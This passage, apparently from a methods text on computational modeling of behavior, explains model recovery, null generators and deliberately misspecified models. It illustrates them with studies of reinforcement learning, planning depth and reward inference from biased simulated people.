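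These results could arise even if every model is correct, because people may learn faster in some settings than in others. Alternatively, the estimated learning rate may reflect some other process, such as working memory or reasoning, to a different degree in each task. A separate recovery check for each task can't distinguish these explanations, because each check uses simulated people who learn exactly as that task's model assumes.

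## Simulating from a different model than the one fitted

An ordinary recovery check generates behavior from the same model that it fits, so its results are equally good whether or not that model describes the person. Researchers can learn more about the effects of fitting a wrong model by simulating from one model and fitting another. The table lists the main ways of doing this.

| Test | Source of the synthetic behavior | What the researcher fits | Output |
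|---|---|---|---|
| Model recovery | Each candidate model in turn | All the candidates | How often model comparison picks the generating model |
| Null generator | The fitted model with one effect removed | The full model | How large an effect the procedure reports when there is none |
| Deliberate misspecification | A process that differs from the model in a known way | The usual model | How far the estimates are from the truth |

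### Model recovery

Researchers often fit several models and keep the one that fits best. Model recovery tests whether that contest tends to pick the right one:

1. Choose generating parameters for each candidate model, preferably close to values fitted to real people.
2. Simulate many people from each candidate.
3. Fit every candidate to every synthetic person.
4. Pick a winner for each person, using the same criterion as for the real data.
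5. Count the wins in a table with one row for each generating model and one column for each winner.

Dividing each count by its row total gives the probability that a model wins if it generated the data. Danwitz and colleagues call this the confusion matrix. Dividing by the column total gives the inverse confusion matrix, which is the probability that a model generated the data if it wins. The inverse matrix is usually more useful because a researcher with real data knows which model won but not which one generated the data.

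How often a model is selected when it generated the data can differ greatly from how often it generated the data when it is selected. Suppose a researcher compares the traveler's plain softmax model with one that adds lapses, using a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. The traveler makes 50 choices where only ten minutes is at stake and 50 where only a pound is at stake. Two weights can reproduce the two choice rates exactly, so a lapse parameter never improves the fit and the criterion always selects the plain model. The plain model therefore scores 100 percent along its row, but it is also selected every time the lapse model generated the data. If the researcher simulated equally many travelers from each model, the plain model generated the data in only half the cases where it was selected.

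Adding choices where one route is both faster and cheaper makes it possible to tell the models apart, but this can take a lot of data. If the traveler lapses on a fifth of her choices and makes 50 choices of each of the three kinds, the lapse model has the better BIC less than 10 percent of the time. With 1,000 choices of each kind, it has the better BIC about 80 percent of the time.

Danwitz and colleagues ran the full procedure on five models of their slot-machine game. The main model, which they also used in their parameter recovery check, has an exploration bonus and a tendency to repeat choices. Another model lacks the tendency to repeat, a third lacks both features, and the other two learn at fixed rates without tracking uncertainty. They simulated 64 players from each model, with 300 choices per player, and judged each fit by how well it predicted choices left out of the fitting.

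The main model won for 51 of the 64 players simulated from it, or 80 percent. It also won for eight players simulated without the tendency to repeat and two simulated with neither extra. So 51 of its 61 wins were correct, or 84 percent.

The 84 percent figure depends on simulating equal numbers of each kind of player. Suppose only one in ten real people has both extras and the other nine have only the exploration bonus. The main model would then win for 80 percent of the first group and 12.5 percent of the second, and only about 41 percent of its wins would be correct. Researchers don't know the real proportions, so they should treat the inverse matrix as an illustration of one assumed mix.

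Danwitz and colleagues report lower recovery for the four simpler models, and the parameter values may be part of the reason. In the model with only an exploration bonus, they drew the bonus from a distribution with mean 0.15 and SD 0.76, which puts almost half of the players within 0.5 of zero. A player whose bonus is close to zero behaves almost exactly like one without a bonus, so model comparison ought to favor the simpler model.

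Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, varied how strongly synthetic people relied on expected reward when searching a grid of 25 squares. They chose each square partly by its expected reward and partly by its closeness to the last square, with a weight between 0 and 1 on reward. With ten people at each weight, the BIC picked the mixed model for everyone at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. It wrongly picked the model without rewards for six of the ten at 0.1, and the model with only rewards for eight at 0.9. A single recovery rate for the mixed model would hide how much recovery depends on the weight.

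### A model that recovers its parameters but loses the contest

The adolescent learning study by Rosenbaum and colleagues shows how far parameter recovery and model recovery can diverge. The researchers compared four models. The first has one learning rate, and the second has separate rates for outcomes better and worse than expected. The third has one such pair of rates for free choices and another for forced trials, where only one machine is available. The fourth has a single learning rate but lets subjective value grow faster or slower than the number of points.

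Each entry below is the percentage of synthetic participants for whom the generating model had a better BIC than the rival.

| Generating model | Against one rate | Against two rates | Against four rates | Against utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate | – | 98 | 100 | 97 |
| Two rates | 57 | – | 99 | 65 |
| Four rates | 50 | 31 | – | 39 |
| Utility | 58 | 76 | 99 | – |

The two-rate model had a better BIC than the four-rate model for 69 percent of the participants simulated from the four-rate model. Yet the four-rate model's parameters recovered well, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.90. The estimates can track the true learning rates even when the extra rates improve the fit too little to offset the BIC penalty. For each parameter, that penalty is the logarithm of the number of choices. With 108 free choices, two extra parameters add about 9.4 points, so they have to raise the log-likelihood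 by at least 4.7.

The table implies that, with equal numbers of both kinds of learner, a win for the four-rate model over the two-rate model would be correct about 97 percent of the time, because two-rate learners almost never produce one. A win for the two-rate model would be correct only about 59 percent of the time.

The result from the real participants was less informative. The median BIC was 131.9 for the two-rate model and 141.3 for the four-rate model. Taken alone, this is weak evidence that people learn equally from free and forced trials. But the gap is almost exactly the penalty for two parameters, which suggests that the extra rates hardly improved the fit for a typical participant. Checking how often synthetic four-rate learners show so little improvement would be a stronger test than counting how often each model wins.

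The two-rate and utility models were nearly tied on the real data. Rosenbaum and colleagues broke the tie by simulating choices from each participant's fitted values. Choices simulated from the two-rate model correlated with the real ones at 0.92, against 0.89 for the utility model. Their model recovery used only the BIC, so it doesn't measure how often this tie-breaker would pick the right model. They could have applied the tie-breaker to the synthetic participants too.

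Model recovery is easier when a study only needs to choose one model for a whole group. In *Ageing is associated with disrupted reinforcement learning*, Cutler, Wittmann and colleagues (2021) had younger and older adults learn which symbols earned points for themselves, for another person or for nobody. Their four models differed in whether people had separate learning rates and separate softmax parameters for these recipients. The researchers simulated 150 people from each model, compared the models across the group, and repeated this ten times. They report that the comparison identified the generating model. Small differences in fit that would be inconclusive for one person add up over 150 people. The check therefore supports the conclusion that separate learning rates describe the group best, but not that they describe any particular participant best.

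### Null generators

A null generator is useful when the researcher wants to know whether the fitting procedure could have produced a particular finding by itself. The researcher sets the effect in question to zero, leaves everything else as close to the fitted model as possible, simulates data, refits the full model and computes the effect again. Repeating this gives the range of estimates to expect when the true effect is zero.

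Suppose the traveler makes 50 choices about a pound on weekdays and 50 at weekends. The researcher fits log-odds to each set and uses the absolute difference between them to measure how much her preference varies. In the null generator, her log-odds are 1 every day, but random error still produces an average difference of about 0.36, so a difference of 0.4 in the real data would be unremarkable.

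This false effect is larger for people with stronger preferences, because their estimates are noisier. A traveler whose log-odds are always 2 shows an average difference of about 0.49. If richer people care less about a pound, they would appear steadier than poorer people even though nobody's preferences change. The resulting correlation between income and variability would come entirely from the average strength of the preference. A signed difference, such as weekdays minus weekends, is safer because its random errors average out to about zero.

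### The foresight study

Kim and colleagues encountered this problem in their study of how far ahead people plan. On the simulated road crossing, people had 30 seconds to reach the other side and lost points for collisions. On the simulated highway, they earned points faster at higher speeds.

The researchers fitted their model in two stages. They first learned one reward function and four policies, one for each planning depth. The depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps on the crossing and 12 to 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) on the highway. A policy with depth h adds up the reward over at most h steps and uses a learned estimate for later rewards. During training, a classifier that contains the reward function learns to tell the participants' actions from those of the policies, while the policies learn to earn that reward.

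In the second stage, the researchers froze the reward and the policies and fitted a router, a small neural network that gives each depth h a probability p(h | s) in each state s. The probability of an action is then

π(a | s) = Σ_h p(h | s) · π_h(a | s)

where π_h is the policy for depth h. The router is fitted to make the participant's recorded actions as probable as possible.

Kim and colleagues summarized each participant's router with two numbers. The depth shift is the average depth in dangerous states minus the average depth in safe ones. On the crossing, for example, it compares standing on the road beside a vehicle with standing off the road. Depth variability measures how much the router's probabilities change from state to state:

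variability = H(average of p(h | s)) − average of H(p(h | s))

Both averages are over states, and H is entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads over the depths. Suppose a participant spends half the time in each of two states. In one state the router gives 80 percent to depth 2 and 20 percent to depth 10, and in the other it gives the reverse. Variability is then 0.19. If the router gives each depth 50 percent in both states, variability is zero. Variability cannot be negative, so random error in the router tends to increase it, as with the traveler's absolute difference.

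On the crossing, people with higher anxiety scores had lower depth variability. The rank correlation was −0.295 (p = 0.033), or −0.225 (p = 0.108) after controlling for task score. This might mean that anxious people adapt their planning less to the situation. On the highway, people with higher scores for motor impulsivity, a tendency to act without thinking, had larger depth shifts. That correlation was 0.290 (p = 0.048), or 0.423 (p = 0.003) with the same control.

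For the recovery check, a synthetic agent replayed the maps or traffic scenarios that each participant had faced. At every step, it drew a depth from that participant's router and an action from the policy for that depth. The researchers then refitted the router with the same number of training steps as before, but kept the policies fixed.

The depth shift recovered well. The rank correlation between generating and refitted values was 0.90 on the crossing and 0.72 to 0.84 in three training runs on the highway. The correlation for depth variability on the crossing was 0.59.

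Kim and colleagues then removed the effect of interest by making each agent use the same depth probabilities in every state, so true depth variability and true depth shift were zero. In the main version, these were the participant's average probabilities. On the crossing, refitting still gave a median variability of 0.25, compared with 0.43 when the fitted routers generated the data, so more than half of the usual value can appear without any dependence on the state. The median size of the depth shift fell much more, from 0.73 to 0.18.

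In the highway task, the researchers also gave every agent either the group's average probabilities or those of another participant chosen at random. The table shows how the refitted measures correlated with the questionnaires. The highway figures control for task score.

| Source of the behavior | Crossing: variability and anxiety | Highway: depth shift and impulsivity |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.295 | 0.42 |
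| Fitted routers | −0.17 | 0.28 |
| Own average in every state | −0.24 | −0.01 |
| Group average in every state | not run | −0.03 |
| Another participant's average | not run | −0.19 to 0.11 |

Removing state dependence did not weaken the anxiety correlation, which was −0.17 with it and −0.24 without it. With 52 people, that difference means little. Kim and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the correlation could come from the average depth probabilities alone. For example, anxious participants may rely on a narrower mix of depths overall, which leaves less room for the router to fit spurious changes between states. So the correlation is not evidence that anxious people adapt their planning less than others, though this doesn't prove that they adapt it as much.

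The length of the router's training is another reason for caution. As training increased from 250 to 10,000 steps, average variability on the crossing rose from 0.31 to 1.13, while predictions on held-out episodes got worse. Both changes would be expected if the router was increasingly fitting noise. Over the same range, the anxiety correlation strengthened from −0.13 to −0.34.

The highway result holds up much better against the null generators. None of them produced a correlation near 0.42, so people's average depths don't seem to explain it. But Kim and colleagues point out that some people may plan equally far ahead everywhere and choose more erratically near other cars. On the highway, the deeper policies brake and change lanes more, so the router could classify erratic choices as deeper planning.

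The recovery figures also leave out error from the first stage of the fit. When the researchers retrained the whole highway model, the depth shifts from different runs had an average rank correlation of 0.20. If errors in the router were the only problem, recovery correlations near 0.8 would imply agreement of around 0.6 between runs. The policies that the check held fixed are therefore probably a larger source of error than the router it tested. Averaging three runs, as Kim and colleagues did, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They suggest repeating the check with independently generated agents and the full fitting procedure.

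### Deliberately wrong models

To measure how a wrong model distorts estimates, the researcher picks an assumption of the model that people plausibly violate, simulates people who violate it to different degrees, fits the usual model, and records how the estimates move away from the true values. Model recovery and null generators don't measure this distortion.

The traveler's lapses are an easy case. When she pays attention, she values ten minutes at £3, but fitting the plain model to unlimited data gives £2.58 if she lapses on 10 percent of her choices and £2.23 if she lapses on 30 percent. A planner who will build a road if ten minutes are worth more than £2.50 would wrongly decide against it if the traveler lapses on more than about 13 percent of her choices. The researcher still doesn't know how often she lapses, but can now look for evidence of whether it is more often than that.

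A well-known danger in learning studies is mistaking a tendency to repeat choices for asymmetric learning from good and bad outcomes. Suppose a person values two options at 0.5 each, learns at a rate of 0.3 from both kinds of outcome, and has a β of 3. After she picks one option, a reward of 1 raises its value to 0.65 and a reward of 0 lowers it to 0.35, so her log-odds of picking it again are 0.45 or −0.45. If she also tends to repeat any choice, and this adds 0.3 to both log-odds, they become 0.75 after a reward and −0.15 after none.

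A model without repetition can match these numbers only by changing the learning rates. With β fixed at 3, the rates must be 0.5 for good outcomes and 0.1 for bad ones. The researcher would conclude that she learns five times as fast from good outcomes as from bad ones, when she learns equally from both. Over many trials, values build up, so the distortion wouldn't be this exact, but it would go in the same direction.

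In 2021, Sugawara and Katahira proposed fitting both processes in one model to separate them. They applied it to two published data sets in which other researchers had found asymmetric learning, and confirmed the asymmetry in only one.

None of the four models in the adolescent study includes a tendency to repeat choices. Repeating choices would probably make people appear to learn more from good outcomes than bad ones, but participants on average seemed to do the opposite. Repetition is therefore unlikely to explain the average. It could still affect the finding that this pattern was strongest in adolescents, if they repeat choices less than children and adults. Simulating people of different ages who differ only in repetition would show how large that effect could be.

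### Simulated people with biases

IRL researchers have used the same approach to study reward inference from people who plan badly. In 2021, Chan, Critch and Dragan modeled a range of planning biases as changes to the Bellman equation. They found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could give worse results than ignoring the behavior and keeping the prior.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, asked whether adjusting β could make up for a wrong model of planning. Their simulated people moved around a grid whose colored squares carried different rewards, and followed the softmax rule with a β of 1 under one of three biased ways of valuing the future. Myopic people discounted later rewards too heavily. Extremal people paid too much attention to the largest reward along a path. Optimistic people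 exaggerated the chance of good outcomes:

believed probability ∝ true probability · exp(τ · value)

A positive τ makes a person optimistic and a negative one makes them pessimistic. Suppose a side road is fast on half of all mornings, and a driver values a fast trip at 3 and a slow one at 0. With τ = 0.5, she acts as if the chance of a fast trip were 82 percent and values the road at 2.45. A researcher who assumes the driver knows the true chance would infer that she values a fast trip at 4.9.

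Ghosal and colleagues inferred rewards from each simulated biased person in three ways: with β fixed at 1, with an estimated β, and with the correct model of the bias. To estimate β, they gave the person four known rewards and observed five pieces of behavior for each. They then used that β to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of behavior, and measured the regret from acting on the inferred reward.

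For demonstrations, estimating β reduced regret for the myopic and extremal people but not for the optimistic ones. A large gap often remained between using the estimated β and using the correct model. Adjusting β can reduce the weight that the fit gives to misleading behavior, but it can't correct for the direction in which the behavior is misleading.

The researchers looked for the cause by calculating what each fit would give with unlimited data. For myopic people, the best β was similar whatever reward they were pursuing, so a value measured with known rewards also worked for unknown ones. For optimistic people, the best β varied much more with the reward. When optimism or pessimism was extreme, the softmax model could not reproduce the behavior well with any reward.

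Severe myopia caused a failure that is harder to notice from the fit. With a discount factor of 0.1, the softmax model fitted the behavior almost perfectly and β hardly varied between rewards, yet the reward inferred with it still led to more regret than the one inferred with the correct model. Many different rewards explained the behavior about equally well.

Even when the simulated people followed the softmax rule, assuming the wrong β could harm recovery of the reward. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose one route is worth 1 more than another and a person takes the worse one. With β = 1, the true reward gives that choice a probability of 27 percent. With β = 5, the probability is 0.7 percent, so a single mistake all but rules out the true reward.

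They therefore advise erring toward a low β. This is sensible for an assistant that only has to find the best action, but it would be risky for a researcher who wants the size of the weights, because halving the assumed β doubles the estimated weights.

An alternative is to learn the bias from the data too. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this by training a neural network to imitate how a simulated person plans. This could be more accurate than assuming the wrong bias, but they lost more accuracy by replacing an exact planner with a network than they gained by learning the bias.

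### Good predictions and wrong responses

The distortion can also be in the model's predictions. A reward model is often meant to predict what people would do under new conditions, and then the important error is in how its predictions change. Xie measured this error with synthetic players of a slot-machine game whose payouts drift over 200 choices. In the clearest version, the players made 10 percent of their choices at random and otherwise always followed the values they had learned from past rewards.

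Xie fitted three kinds of neural network to these choices, and a simple model with one learning rate and one β for everyone. He then replaced each player's past rewards with another player's, left the past choices unchanged, and computed how each fitted model's predictions changed. Because he knew the generating process, he could also compute the correct change. The response error is half the sum, over the four machines, of the differences between the model's changes and the correct ones, so a perfect model scores zero.

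| Model | Typical probability given to the actual choice | Response error |
|---|---|---|
| Generating process | 70% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned Llama language model | 68% | 0.54 |
| Recurrent network | 66% | 0.50 |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 63% | 0.59 |
| Simple learning model | 57% | 0.41 |

The Llama model predicted choices almost as well as the generating process did. But when Xie swapped the rewards, the generating process gave the actual choices a typical probability of 9 percent, while the Llama model still gave them 56 percent. The players chose entirely by reward, but a researcher who looked only at the fitted model would have concluded that rewards hardly mattered to them.

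The networks could do this because past choices carry information about past rewards. A player who has picked the same machine ten times has probably been winning on it. A Llama model trained without seeing any rewards still gave the actual choices a typical probability of 62 percent.

The simple model made the worst predictions but had the smallest response error. Simple models do not always have the smallest response error. In Xie's grid-search task, the Llama model did better than the simple one on both measures when the players chose by reward. Accurate predictions of held-out choices are evidence for a model, but those choices come from the same conditions as the data used to fit it. These results show that a model can predict held-out choices well and still respond wrongly when conditions change.

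### Alternatives nobody simulated

All of these tests depend on the researcher's list of alternatives. Model comparison ranks one candidate best even if every candidate is wrong, and Danwitz and colleagues note that adding another candidate can change the results of model recovery.

Suppose the traveler's attention never lapses, but on a fifth of her choices she takes whichever route her phone lists first, and the phone lists routes in random order. Her choice rates exactly match those of someone who lapses on a fifth of her choices. With enough data, the lapse model would beat the plain one, and model recovery between the two would look excellent, but the researcher would still be wrong about why she takes the worse route. The simulations would not reveal this error because none of them included a traveler who follows the list. If the researcher had recorded the list order, comparing her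 choices when the faster route was listed first with those when it was listed second would have revealed the habit.

The real behavior is therefore usually the best source of new alternatives. A researcher can simulate from the winning model, look for patterns in the real data that are missing from the simulated data, such as long runs of the same choice, and then add a process that might produce them.

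An experiment can also test an interpretation without a complete list of alternative explanations. Kim and colleagues suggest putting people under time pressure, which earlier research has linked to shallower planning. If their measure reflects foresight, the inferred planning depth should fall. Erratic choices under pressure could produce the same drop, so the researcher would also need to measure how erratic people's choices become.
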